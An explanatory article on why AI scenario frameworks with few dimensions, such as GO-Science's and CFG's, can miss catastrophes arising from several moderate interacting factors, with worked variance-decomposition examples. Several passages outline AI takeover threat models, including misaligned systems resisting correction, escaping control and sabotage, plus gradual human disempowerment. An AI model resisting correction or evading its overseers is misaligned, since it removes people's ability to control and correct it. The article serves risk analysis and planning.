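# AI catastrophe pathways that low-dimensional scenario frameworks miss

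## Describing AI futures with a few dimensions

A low-dimensional scenario framework describes possible futures of artificial intelligence (AI) using a few factors, usually two to six, called *dimensions* or axes. Each dimension has a low end and a high end. Common dimensions are how fast AI systems gain new abilities and who controls those systems. A *scenario* is one combination of settings on the dimensions, usually with a story attached. Governments, think tanks and AI companies use these frameworks to test plans against futures nobody can predict.

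Critics suspect that frameworks with only a few dimensions miss some paths to catastrophe. These frameworks make it easy to picture a future with one extreme condition, such as AI improving almost overnight or one government owning all of it. It is harder to picture several moderate conditions that do little harm separately but a great deal together. If such a combination could cause a catastrophe, a planner with a short list of scenarios might never include it.

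### Why planners write scenarios

Most forecasting models extrapolate past trends. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, explains that this stops working over long periods because the models assume the system operates in a fixed way, but the system changes.

The oil company Shell ran into this problem in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack, who headed its business environment division for a decade, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. They work while conditions stay much the same, he said, but fail at the big shifts, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Shell's planners stopped looking for the one right projection and instead wrote several plausible stories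 about the conditions the company might face.

AI is also hard to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two expert surveys taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the surveys, to 2047. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the crowd's forecasts only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, experts and forecasters with strong track records debated AI extinction risk for months, but their views did not converge.

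Even predicting the right category of disaster may not help much. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations that followed did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, by preparing for plausible and serious futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

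### How a two-axis grid works

The best-known way to produce scenarios is a grid with two axes. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) reports that researchers regard it as the standard approach. In GO-Science's version, workshop participants list at least ten factors that are both important and uncertain, and restate each as a line between two opposite outcomes, "the extremes of the uncertainty". They sort the lines into two groups that are independent of each other, and each group becomes one axis. The axes cross to form four quadrants, and the participants describe life in each quadrant and name it.

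GO-Science built scenarios for British society in 2050 using two axes, one for social cohesion and institutional trust and the other for growth and technological progress. Two of the scenarios were "Atomised Society" and "Slow Lane Society".

Each of the four stories sits at a *corner*, a combination in which every dimension is at its low or high end. This can leave out many futures, because one axis often combines several variables. For example, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) offers the pace of AI adoption as a sample axis, with "Rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "Slow, uneven adoption" at the other. That axis has no place for rapid but uneven adoption, which is a plausible outcome.

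Scenario frameworks that stop at two axes do so mostly because people have trouble with more. FoAM, a network of studios, warns in its workshop instructions that participants struggle to keep extra dimensions in their heads. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning by hand at around four to six factors, depending on how many settings each one has.

Planners can also use points between the ends of each dimension. Convergence Analysis sketches a three-by-three grid. One axis is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. AGI could arrive in about five years, in about twenty, or not in any way that disturbs business as usual. The other axis is how hard it proves to make AI safe, which could be easy, intermediate or close to impossible. Unlike a two-by-two grid, which has only corner cells, this grid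 has a cell in the centre, with AGI in about twenty years and a safety problem of intermediate difficulty. That cell is *moderate*, meaning away from both ends of each dimension as the framework defines them.

AGI within twenty years would strike most people as drastic, and it counts as "moderate" here only relative to the other positions on the axis.

Wack also criticised grids. His first grid, made for Shell's French company around 1970, crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with France's oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). It produced "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions" that managers could do little with. Studying how the uncertainties affected one another was more helpful.

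### When factors interact

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, most patients can safely take an ordinary dose of either nitroglycerin, which relieves chest pain, or sildenafil (Viagra), which treats erectile dysfunction. Taken together, the two drugs can lower blood pressure to a fatal level, and a pharmacist who checked only the size of each dose would miss the danger.

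Interactions between dimensions can reverse which AI future seems preferable. Considered alone, AGI in twenty years looks safer than AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare. But Convergence Analysis notes that an earlier arrival might be better if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to write down a more worrying case. It defines a gap

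$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems can consequentially do at time *t*, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Subtraction alone is not an interaction, because an extra unit of capability widens the gap by one unit whatever the level of control. The interaction appears if trouble starts only past a threshold. Suppose it starts once capability exceeds control. Then a rise in capability from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale changes nothing where control stands at 7, and tips the balance where control stands at 5. None of those numbers is near the end of its scale.

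The real quantities have no such units, and according to the paper, a widening gap does not establish that catastrophe will follow. The paper also states that fairly limited systems can become hard to control once people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

### Three dimensions and the dangers at their ends

Three dimensions recur in writing on AI futures: the speed of capability growth, the concentration of power, and whether AI systems stay under human control. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, arranges its five scenarios by the first two. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* lists unknowns that include what the best models can do, who owns them and how safe they are, and says that these "will interact in unpredictable ways".

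Each dimension has a familiar *threat model* at one end. A threat model, or pathway, is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe.

Rapid takeoff is at the fast end of the speed dimension. AI systems become good enough at programming and research to build their successors, each generation builds the next one faster, and capabilities improve too quickly for any institution to respond. At the concentrated end of the power dimension, a company, a state or a small group uses its control of the most capable systems to seize power that nobody can later take back. If human control of AI fails completely, misaligned AI takes over. Systems whose goals conflict with what people want become capable enough to resist correction, and then to make the decisions that matter.

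Unlike the other extremes, rapid takeoff does no harm by itself, but it shortens the time available to deal with everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with accelerating progress, then lists AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate items among a larger set of challenges. The extremes can also coincide. In the classic takeover story, a single system quickly becomes vastly more capable and escapes control, which places the story at the end of two dimensions. Other takeover stories unfold slowly, with many systems and no sudden jump.

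*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word *catastrophic* only for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, with no possibility of recovery. The difference matters particularly for slow pathways, because a society in gradual decline may still have time to notice and recover.

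### Misuse, accident and structure

An older approach sorts AI risks by cause. In *misuse*, a person uses AI to do harm, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an *accident*, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to capture only the last step in a causal chain. They added a *structural* perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions.

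Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an example. Its interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but they could have had this effect without anyone misusing them and without any malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

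AI could similarly make war more likely by changing states' incentives. If it helped a state track an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, the enemy might fear losing its ability to retaliate. That fear would give it a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. A war could start this way without either side using autonomous weapons.

The conditions under which AI systems are developed also shape those systems. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the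 project. Disabling an emergency brake is a drastic step in itself, yet Uber in 2018 would not have stood out on any axis that a planner might have drawn for the future of driverless cars, such as how capable they are or who owns them.

Grey and Segerie use a newer division into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Their systemic risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, mass unemployment, human dependence on AI and the concentration of power, none of which requires a single AI system to behave badly. They also expect most real cases to mix the categories, so the labels work better as a list of causes to check than as mutually exclusive categories. A framework with few dimensions can still capture some structural risks, since the concentration of power is both on their list and one of the three recurring dimensions.

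Still, there are reasons to expect these frameworks to miss structural risks more often than the others. The usual axes describe AI systems and their owners, while a structural risk can lie in the relations among many people and organisations, each behaving unremarkably. Planners also have practical reasons to prefer crises with a clear beginning. Mengesha and colleagues, who design scenarios for government emergency planning, give each of three axes two settings, which makes eight scenarios for every class of threat. Where possible, they chose threats with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to tell when a crisis has begun and where to intervene. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they took a more severe one. These choices are sensible for emergency planning, but they are likely to leave out a slow decline, which has no trigger event.

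### A testable version of the worry

The suspicion depends on whether there is a plausible pathway to existential catastrophe in which no factor reaches its extreme and, if so, whether a framework of a few dimensions would show it.

Any such pathway ends in an extreme state by definition, so "no extreme" has to refer to the causes. The axes also have to stay fixed during the search for these pathways. Otherwise, anyone could defend the framework by adding an axis for human influence over society, running from full to none, so that a slow loss of influence ends at a corner like any other danger.

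A framework might also capture a pathway imprecisely. GO-Science asks workshop participants to describe work, politics, the economy and international relations for every quadrant, so a good storyteller can bring back factors that the axes left out. Some pathways that look moderate may also require an extreme, such as AI far more capable than any that exists now, and the usual corners may be the right place to look for them.

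There are four main candidates for pathways that low-dimensional frameworks miss. In *gradual disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state until humans lose influence over all three, without any takeover. *Compounding smaller harms* are disruptions, such as fraud, job losses and disinformation, that worsen one another or weaken a society's resilience until a modest shock causes collapse. In a *correlated failure*, several systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier, a data source or a weakness. *Institutional erosion* is the gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its job, such as a court's ability to judge cases or a scientific journal's ability to catch errors.

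## How a catastrophe drops out when dimensions are removed

All four candidates supposedly need several conditions at once, so whether a framework can lose them partly depends on arithmetic. Engineers use the same mathematics on computer models of river floods, epidemics and aircraft wings to find out which inputs they can safely ignore.

### Averaging over the missing factors

We can write the harm in a possible future as a function $f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$, where each $x$ is the level of one factor, such as how widely companies use AI. For simplicity, we let $f$ equal 1 if a catastrophe follows and 0 otherwise, though it could instead be a number of deaths.

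A framework with two axes keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and leaves the rest unspecified. In any cell of the grid, some settings of the missing factors may lead to catastrophe and others may not. The fairest number to write in the cell is the average of $f$ over the missing factors, weighted by how likely their settings are:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_1, \dots, x_n) \mid x_1, x_2\,]$$

Since $f$ is 0 or 1, this average is the probability of catastrophe given the two factors that the planner kept.

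Splitting $f$ into pieces makes it clear what the averaging destroys. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the method in 1948. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes the split as

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{12\cdots n}(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the overall average. Each single-factor term $f_i$ is how much the average changes when we know $x_i$. The pair term $f_{ij}$ measures the interaction between two factors. It is the average given both factors, minus $f_0$ and the two single-factor terms. Similarly, the term for a larger group is the average given every factor in the group, minus $f_0$ and the terms for all smaller groups inside it. Five factors produce 32 terms, including $f_0$.

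Every term except $f_0$ averages to zero over any one of its own factors, so averaging over a missing factor removes every term that contains it. If a framework keeps the first two of three factors, $f_0$, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_{12}$ survive. The framework loses not only $f_3$, the third factor's own effect, but also $f_{13}$, $f_{23}$ and $f_{123}$, which are all the ways the third factor changes the effect of the other two.

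The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$, which measures how much harm differs from one future to another. Each term therefore accounts for a percentage of the total. Sobol′ warns against ranking factors by their single-factor shares alone. For example, the amounts of two chemical elements might each seem unimportant when the substances that matter contain both.

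In an extreme case, the single-factor shares are all zero. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road without rules, and each chooses at random to keep left or right. They collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Knowing what one driver will do leaves the chance of a collision at 50%, so a planner who scored the drivers one by one would conclude that neither mattered.

### Five moderate conditions

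Suppose a catastrophe has five causes: companies use AI widely, they buy it from few suppliers, auditors are weak, AI systems change quickly, and states compete hard over AI. Each cause is independently low, moderate or high, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Each therefore has a 0.75 chance of being at least moderate. The catastrophe happens if all five are, so its probability is $0.75^5$, or about 24%.

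A planner draws a three-by-three grid with speed of change on one axis and scarcity of suppliers on the other. If either is low, there is no catastrophe. If both are at least moderate, a catastrophe still requires the three causes missing from the grid to be at least moderate too. If each independently has a 75% chance of being so, the probability that all three are is $0.75^3$, or about 42%.

| | Suppliers plentiful (low) | Moderate | Suppliers scarce (high) |
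|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change (low) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| Fast change (high) | 0 | 42% | 42% |

The pathway is only partly visible in this grid. Readers can tell that something bad often happens towards the lower right, but not what it is or why it happens less than half the time.

Suppose another planner picks two factors unrelated to the five causes, such as the price of household robots and the popularity of AI-made music. Every cell then has the same value, 24%, because only $f_0$ remains. A planner who had estimated the overall probability of catastrophe would still have the 24%, but people use scenarios to compare futures, and the comparison doesn't show a danger that is equally likely in all of them.

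Even the better grid keeps only about 24% of the variance in harm, a figure that matches the 24% probability by coincidence. Two axes can keep much more. Sobol′ analyzes a function of eight factors in which two matter a great deal and six matter little. The two important factors and their interaction account for about 77% of the variance. Low-dimensional frameworks are a reasonable bet when harm depends mostly on a few factors in this way.

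Sobol′ also reports a suggestion from the chemist Herschel Rabitz that interactions among many inputs at once often matter little in mathematical models. The five-cause example fits this suggestion, since single factors and pairs account for 86% of the variance. But that variance is spread over five causes and ten pairs, and a two-axis grid covers only one pair. Ten grids would recover the full 86%, but few planners would show a minister ten grids.

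Measured by the variance it keeps, a two-axis grid captures rare catastrophes even less well. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, study yes-or-no failures, such as a river overtopping its dyke. In one test they added three independent random quantities and counted a failure when the sum passed a threshold. As they moved the threshold to make failure rarer, more of the variance came from the interaction of all three. The invented catastrophe behaves the same way. If it required all five causes to be extreme instead of moderate, its probability would fall to about 0.1%, and the grid would keep only 1.5% of the variance.

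Scenario writers usually make a fixed assumption about the factors they leave out instead of averaging over them. A writer who leaves auditors off the axes, for example, often assumes that they stay as they are. If the writer assumes that all three missing causes stay low, every cell of the grid shows a zero chance of catastrophe. If the writer assumes that they are moderate, four cells show certain catastrophe. Sobol′ proves that fixing the missing factors at any value can never give a smaller squared error than averaging over them, and here the error is much larger. On a scale where quoting 24% for every future has an error of 100%, the averaged grid has an error of 76%. The grid that assumes low values has an error of 131% and the one that assumes moderate values has an error of 180%, so both are less accurate than using no grid and quoting 24% every time.

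These clean splits require independent factors. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls this a major limitation, and Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that with dependent inputs the shares no longer separate into individual effects and interactions. Real AI factors are surely correlated. This can help a framework, because an axis partly captures a missing factor that is closely correlated with it. But the 24% figure holds only if the five causes are independent. Depending on how they are linked, they could coincide anywhere from 0 to 75% of the time.

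### When the worst corner is enough

The three-by-three grid has a middle row and column, but many frameworks do not. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a standard textbook procedure by Wright and Cairns that, like GO-Science's, uses only the two extremes of each factor. If a planner gave all five causes an axis and wrote a scenario for each of the 32 corners, would the moderate catastrophe disappear?

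If raising any cause never reduces harm (mathematicians call such a relationship *monotone*), the corner scenario where every cause is high is at least as bad as any other combination. A catastrophe anywhere in the middle therefore guarantees one at that corner. This is a serious problem for the claim that corner scenarios hide moderate catastrophes, because many of the conditions people worry about do seem to make things steadily worse.

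The corners put the boundary of the danger in the wrong place. Of the 243 combinations of low, moderate and high, 32 are catastrophic, and only one of those is a corner. That corner has a probability of about 0.1%, while the catastrophe as a whole has a probability of 24%. Someone who read only the 32 corner scenarios would reasonably conclude that catastrophe requires all five causes to be high, and might worry less if one fell to moderate. The most likely combination has all five causes at moderate, and it is as likely as all 32 corners together.

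A catastrophe can vanish from the corners entirely if just one of its causes is dangerous at a moderate level but not at either extreme. Suppose very fast change in AI systems would alarm governments into halting deployment, while moderate change would not. Catastrophe now requires the speed of change to be exactly moderate and the other four causes to be at least moderate. Its probability is $0.5 \times 0.75^4$, or about 16%, but all 32 corners are safe.

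Removing the speed axis would make the catastrophe visible again. On a corners-only grid of suppliers and auditors, with the other causes averaged out, the catastrophe has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.75^2$, or 28%, in the worst corner. Adding an axis can therefore make a framework worse if the planner looks only at the axis's two ends. A good part of the case for hidden pathways depends on the empirical question of whether any real AI danger provokes a response at its extreme and none in the middle.

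### Changing one factor at a time

A model that contains every relevant factor can still mislead people who test it badly. The usual test varies one input at a time while holding the others at their best guesses. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) offers a geometric proof that this is inefficient.

Think of the possible settings of three inputs as the points in a cube with sides of length 1, and start at the centre. Moving one input as far as it goes reaches the middle of a face and never a corner. All the test points therefore lie within the largest ball that fits in the cube. In $n$ dimensions that ball fills a fraction

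$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2 + 1)}$$

of the cube, where $\Gamma$ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. The ball fills 79% of the square in two dimensions, 16% of the cube in five and 0.25% in ten. Even that is flattering, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, point out, because the test points lie on a thin cross inside the ball and explore almost none of it.

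Most of the combinations the test misses lie towards the corners, where several inputs are extreme, but it also misses moderate ones. If each of five inputs moves halfway from the centre towards its end, the resulting point is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.25^2}$, or about 0.56, from the centre. This is outside the ball, whose radius is 0.5, the distance covered by moving a single input all the way to its end.

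In the five-cause example, an analyst who starts with every cause low and changes one at a time makes 11 runs, finds no catastrophe, and would naturally conclude that none of the causes matters. If all five causes start at moderate instead, the catastrophe appears in the first run. Changing one cause at a time finds the catastrophe only if at most one cause is low at the start, so the test fails while most of the causes are still low, which is when a warning would be most useful.

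Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. A test that varies one input at a time would never reach that combination. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reports that 96 of 100 sensitivity analyses published in 2014 did not vary their inputs together.

Saltelli and colleagues list several reasons why modellers keep changing one input at a time. Modellers trust their baseline and dislike straying far from it. Moving many inputs together is more likely to crash the model. When only one input has moved, it is clear what changed the result. And an honest test may produce such a wide range of outcomes that the client does not want to hear it. Most of these reasons apply equally well to a scenario that amounts to "today, but with faster AI". The statistical remedy is to move inputs in groups.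 Scenario discovery goes further by running a model on many combinations of inputs and searching the results for those that lead to dangerous outcomes.

### Keeping whatever varies most

A planner with expert answers about thirty factors might use a statistical method to choose the axes. Principal component analysis, the best-known method, combines many variables into a few composite ones without taking harm into account. *Operator Surrogates* (Schwab, Westermann and Zech, 2026) describes it as finding the directions along which the data vary most.

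Suppose experts disagree widely about investment in AI (a variance of 9) and only slightly about the capacity of auditors (a variance of 1), and their answers to the two questions are unrelated. If harm depends only on auditors' capacity, a single principal component would keep 90% of the variation in the answers and none of the variation in harm.

Statisticians have argued for decades about how often this happens. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, quotes David Cox's 1968 remark that there is "no logical reason" why the outcome should not depend closely on the least important component. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey replied in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such an outcome, but that nature was, in Einstein's words, "tricky, but not downright mean". *On the explanatory power of principal components* (2014) offers a partial mathematical explanation of why the leading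 components often help predict an outcome. But other statisticians have published real examples where the last few components carried important information. van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, adds that an analyst cannot tell from the sizes of the components whether a dropped one matters.

Anyone with a working model of the outcome can use a better method. In *Active Subspaces of Airfoil Shape Parameterizations*, Grey and Constantine (2017) described an aircraft wing's cross-section with ten or eleven numbers. They measured how steeply lift and drag change as each number changes, averaged this over many shapes, and kept the directions with the greatest effect. Two directions were enough for a useful approximation of both lift and drag. A few dimensions can therefore be enough if they are chosen by their effect on the outcome. But nobody can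 run a model of civilisation to find which directions lead to its collapse. The method also relies on slopes, and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope.

Planners in workshops improve on principal components by asking which factors are important as well as which are uncertain, so they do consider harm. But they usually score importance one factor at a time, so they would give each of the two drivers on the road without rules a score of zero.

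### Four ways to be missing

A framework can miss a pathway because it has no axis for a condition the pathway requires. Roth and colleagues show that the textbook procedure makes this likely because it keeps the third-ranked factor, factor C, only as a substitute in case one of the two axes fails. In the five-cause example, the framework loses part of the pathway if its axes include some of the causes, and all of it if they include none.

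Frameworks that consider only combinations of extremes can also miss a pathway. If harm only rises with each factor, they still include the catastrophe but do not show where it begins. If an extreme would provoke a response that prevents the catastrophe, they can miss both. Adding axes does not solve this problem. Roth and colleagues want to replace sliding scales with strict yes-or-no distinctions, and they split one published two-by-two grid of digital futures into four such distinctions, which allow sixteen combinations. This makes room for neglected factors but still leaves out moderate levels of each factor.

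Planners may also screen the combination out. Under the textbook procedure, a team that finds one of its four combinations implausible merges the two axes into one and brings in factor C. A team might doubt that companies could adopt AI widely while auditors stayed weak, because it expects auditors to keep up, and so merge the two factors into a single axis called "AI maturity". No scenario can then combine wide adoption with weak auditors, which the catastrophe requires. Screening is unavoidable once there are hundreds of combinations, but a team's sense of what is plausible is a poor guide to what is probable. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, found the two ideas confused in the scenario literature.

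Finally, a pathway may appear only as a detail in another scenario. A scenario about economic rivalry might mention in passing that auditors have fallen behind. An attentive reader could work out the rest, so this is the mildest of the four cases. But an organisation that tests its plans against each scenario would never test them against a failure of auditing.

Even a pathway that has its own cell loses its order and timing if the cell describes only an end state. Suppose that by 2040 companies use AI everywhere and auditors are strong. In one history, the auditors grew strong first. In another, companies adopted AI first and went a dangerous ten years without effective checks. A grid puts both histories in the same cell. Five causes can rise in 120 different orders and still produce the same end state. The textbook procedure does ask for key events in chronological order, but only at its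 last stage, after the team has chosen which futures will get a story.

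## What published AI scenario frameworks keep and leave out

A finished set of scenarios does not show which combinations its writers rejected, so anyone looking for missing pathways needs to know how they chose. Three teams have documented their choices unusually well: GO-Science for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), CFG for the scenarios it published in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues for the library of AI crises they built for emergency planners.

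### Five British futures

GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly, for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It chose five axes: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. Each axis ran between two "plausible but extreme outcomes" for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

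The team wrote the full stories last, and at that stage could move a scenario inwards from its corner. In GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of this first set, a future called AI "Wild West" scores 3 out of 5 for capability, 3 for use, 2 for both safety and global cooperation, and 5 for access, the only score at an end of the scale. The method therefore allows mostly moderate futures, but only if they started at a corner that survived both the plausibility check and the vote. This excludes combinations that are dangerous only in the middle.

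For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept the method but scored labour displacement and adoption separately, which brought the number of axes to six. Each axis is scored from 1 to 5. Four of the five new scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones. A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete to build the best AI, and a high security score means that AI systems mostly act as intended.

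| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the scenario narratives. The scores in an annex and some chart descriptions differ from them by about a point in places.

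Every scenario has at least one 1 or 5, but this is very little evidence that GO-Science prefers extremes. Six axes with five settings each allow 15,625 combinations, and only 729 of those avoid both ends on every axis, so five combinations picked at random would all include a 1 or a 5 about 79% of the time. Ends make up 14 of the 30 scores in the table, against 12 expected by chance, and none of the five scenarios is a corner, with a 1 or a 5 on every axis. The documented method is much better evidence of what the set could miss, because it began with only corners.

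### Slow pathways in the British text

All four candidate pathways leave traces in the 2026 scenarios, but none has an axis.

The Transformation Economy scenario includes gradual disempowerment. In it, two US companies supply most of the world's leading AI, businesses adopt it everywhere, and only half of the workers it replaces find new jobs. People still approve high-level strategy, but they "override AI less and less" and lose influence over decisions. GO-Science adds in its outlook to 2040 that people will probably become more disempowered even if AI systems remain secure.

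The adoption axis comes closest to measuring delegation, because AI at its high end has "significant access and autonomy". But the axis combines how widely people use AI with how much they let it decide, so it has no distinct score for a future in which only some organisations use AI but delegate almost everything to it. GO-Science gave labour displacement its own axis to avoid this kind of confusion, and could have done the same for delegation.

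Correlated failure gets less space. It appears in the Open Frontier scenario, where cheap models that anyone can download and modify compete with the best commercial ones. There GO-Science lists "cascading multi-agent failures", along with misalignment and sabotage, as a way for operators to lose control of AI systems, but it does not explain how such a cascade would unfold. Dependence on a shared supplier, which could make many systems fail together, is greatest in another scenario, Transformation Economy. There GO-Science mostly discusses the economic consequences, such as profits flowing overseas and the UK's weak position in negotiations.

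Smaller harms are easiest to find in Slow Burn, the mildest of the five futures. In that scenario, hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online, which erodes trust in elections. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and therapy. Workers who lose their jobs often accept large pay cuts, and a fall in AI company valuations temporarily slows the economy. GO-Science reports each harm under a single axis and does not examine how the harms might worsen one another.

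An annex describes how the axes relate to one another. For example, GO-Science expects more secure AI to displace more workers, because employers will trust it with more autonomy. Such links help readers judge whether a scenario is coherent, and this one illustrates how reducing one danger can increase another. But the links mostly describe which settings tend to occur together. An interaction here concerns how much harm the settings do jointly, and two factors can interact strongly even if they rarely coincide.

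Institutional erosion appears in several futures. In Transformation Economy, AI makes applications and complaints so easy to produce that they could swamp the offices that handle them, and GO-Science writes that reduced friction "overwhelms institutions". Companies also stop hiring beginners, which removes the usual route to becoming an expert. Even in Augmented Growth, the most favourable future, workers' skills decay, which GO-Science notes is a particular concern in high-stakes industries.

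The scenarios are of little use for judging whether the state could still respond. GO-Science leaves out all intervention by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each future. This is sensible for a policy exercise, but it means officials assume in all five scenarios that a department could carry out the plan they are testing.

GO-Science states that its axes "do not explicitly focus on societal impacts" and suggests that users look further into loneliness, inequality, job quality and education. It also acknowledges assuming that more capable AI generally brings more adoption, although legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low.

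The opposite mismatch, in which organisations use fairly limited AI for nearly everything, is more worrying for slow pathways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warned that limited systems can become hard to control once people deploy them widely enough. Among the five scenarios, adoption scores reach only 3 when the capability score is 1.

### From 25 factors to nine

CFG wanted to handle more factors than a grid allows. Its team started with 25 factors, which it called parameters, each of which could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. It then cut the list to nine by looking for "causal independence", meaning that each parameter had to be as independent of the others as possible. This ruled out parameters that acted mainly through other parameters or mainly followed from them.

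Two of the nine concern what AI can do: whether agents can reliably carry out useful office work, and whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another two concern safety: whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers can align systems too capable for people to supervise. The other five concern whether the US has a narrow lead over China, whether one developer is clearly ahead of the others, whether anyone can download powerful models, whether the race between the US and China is escalating, and whether there is a binding international safety agreement. None of the nine describes how a society changes as it comes to rely on AI.

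Job loss and rapid uptake might have filled that gap, but CFG treated both as consequences of other factors. It defined job loss as AI raising US unemployment by at least five percentage points. It dropped this factor because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the parameter for automated research partly captures. It defined rapid uptake as more than a billion weekly users, which it expected to follow from capabilities, alignment and competition among developers.

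A framework can drop a downstream factor without losing information if the remaining factors fully determine it. GO-Science's scenarios suggest that they don't. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, yet labour displacement is 2 in one and 4 in the other. According to GO-Science, this could happen because customers may prefer to deal with a person, the law may require one, and companies may use AI to produce more with the same staff. These scores and explanations are scenario writers' judgements, not measurements, but they are a good reason not to treat job loss as a by-product of capability.

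The nine parameters that passed the filter for independence can still interact, just as nitroglycerin and sildenafil can kill in combination even though neither drug causes a patient to take the other. The filter tends to remove factors with several causes, and loops in which an effect acts back on its causes. Suppose that job losses reduce tax revenue, a poorer government supervises AI less, and weaker supervision lets companies replace more workers. Job loss is then both an effect of AI and an influence on it. A writer could still put this loop into a story, but the parameters would not prompt anyone to do so.

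Cutting upstream factors has a similar drawback. CFG removed a global economic crisis from the list because it would act through the other parameters, by making it harder for AI developers to raise money. But in a pathway of accumulating harms, a recession could be the modest shock that brings down a society already weakened by AI. The filter was not biased towards extremes, though, since CFG also cut a leap to superintelligence in under a month, as upstream, and AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, as downstream.

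### What a yes-or-no parameter hides

CFG treats each parameter as true or false, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Unlike GO-Science's pairs of extremes, these combinations cover every possible future, because each future falls on one side or the other of every threshold. The framework therefore includes moderate futures, but it puts them in the same cells as mild or extreme ones.

CFG's guardrails parameter uses a threshold for large-scale misuse that includes a change of more than 3% in an election outcome. If that threshold applies to each election separately, AI-driven persuasion could shift twenty elections by 2% each and the guardrails would still count as sufficient.

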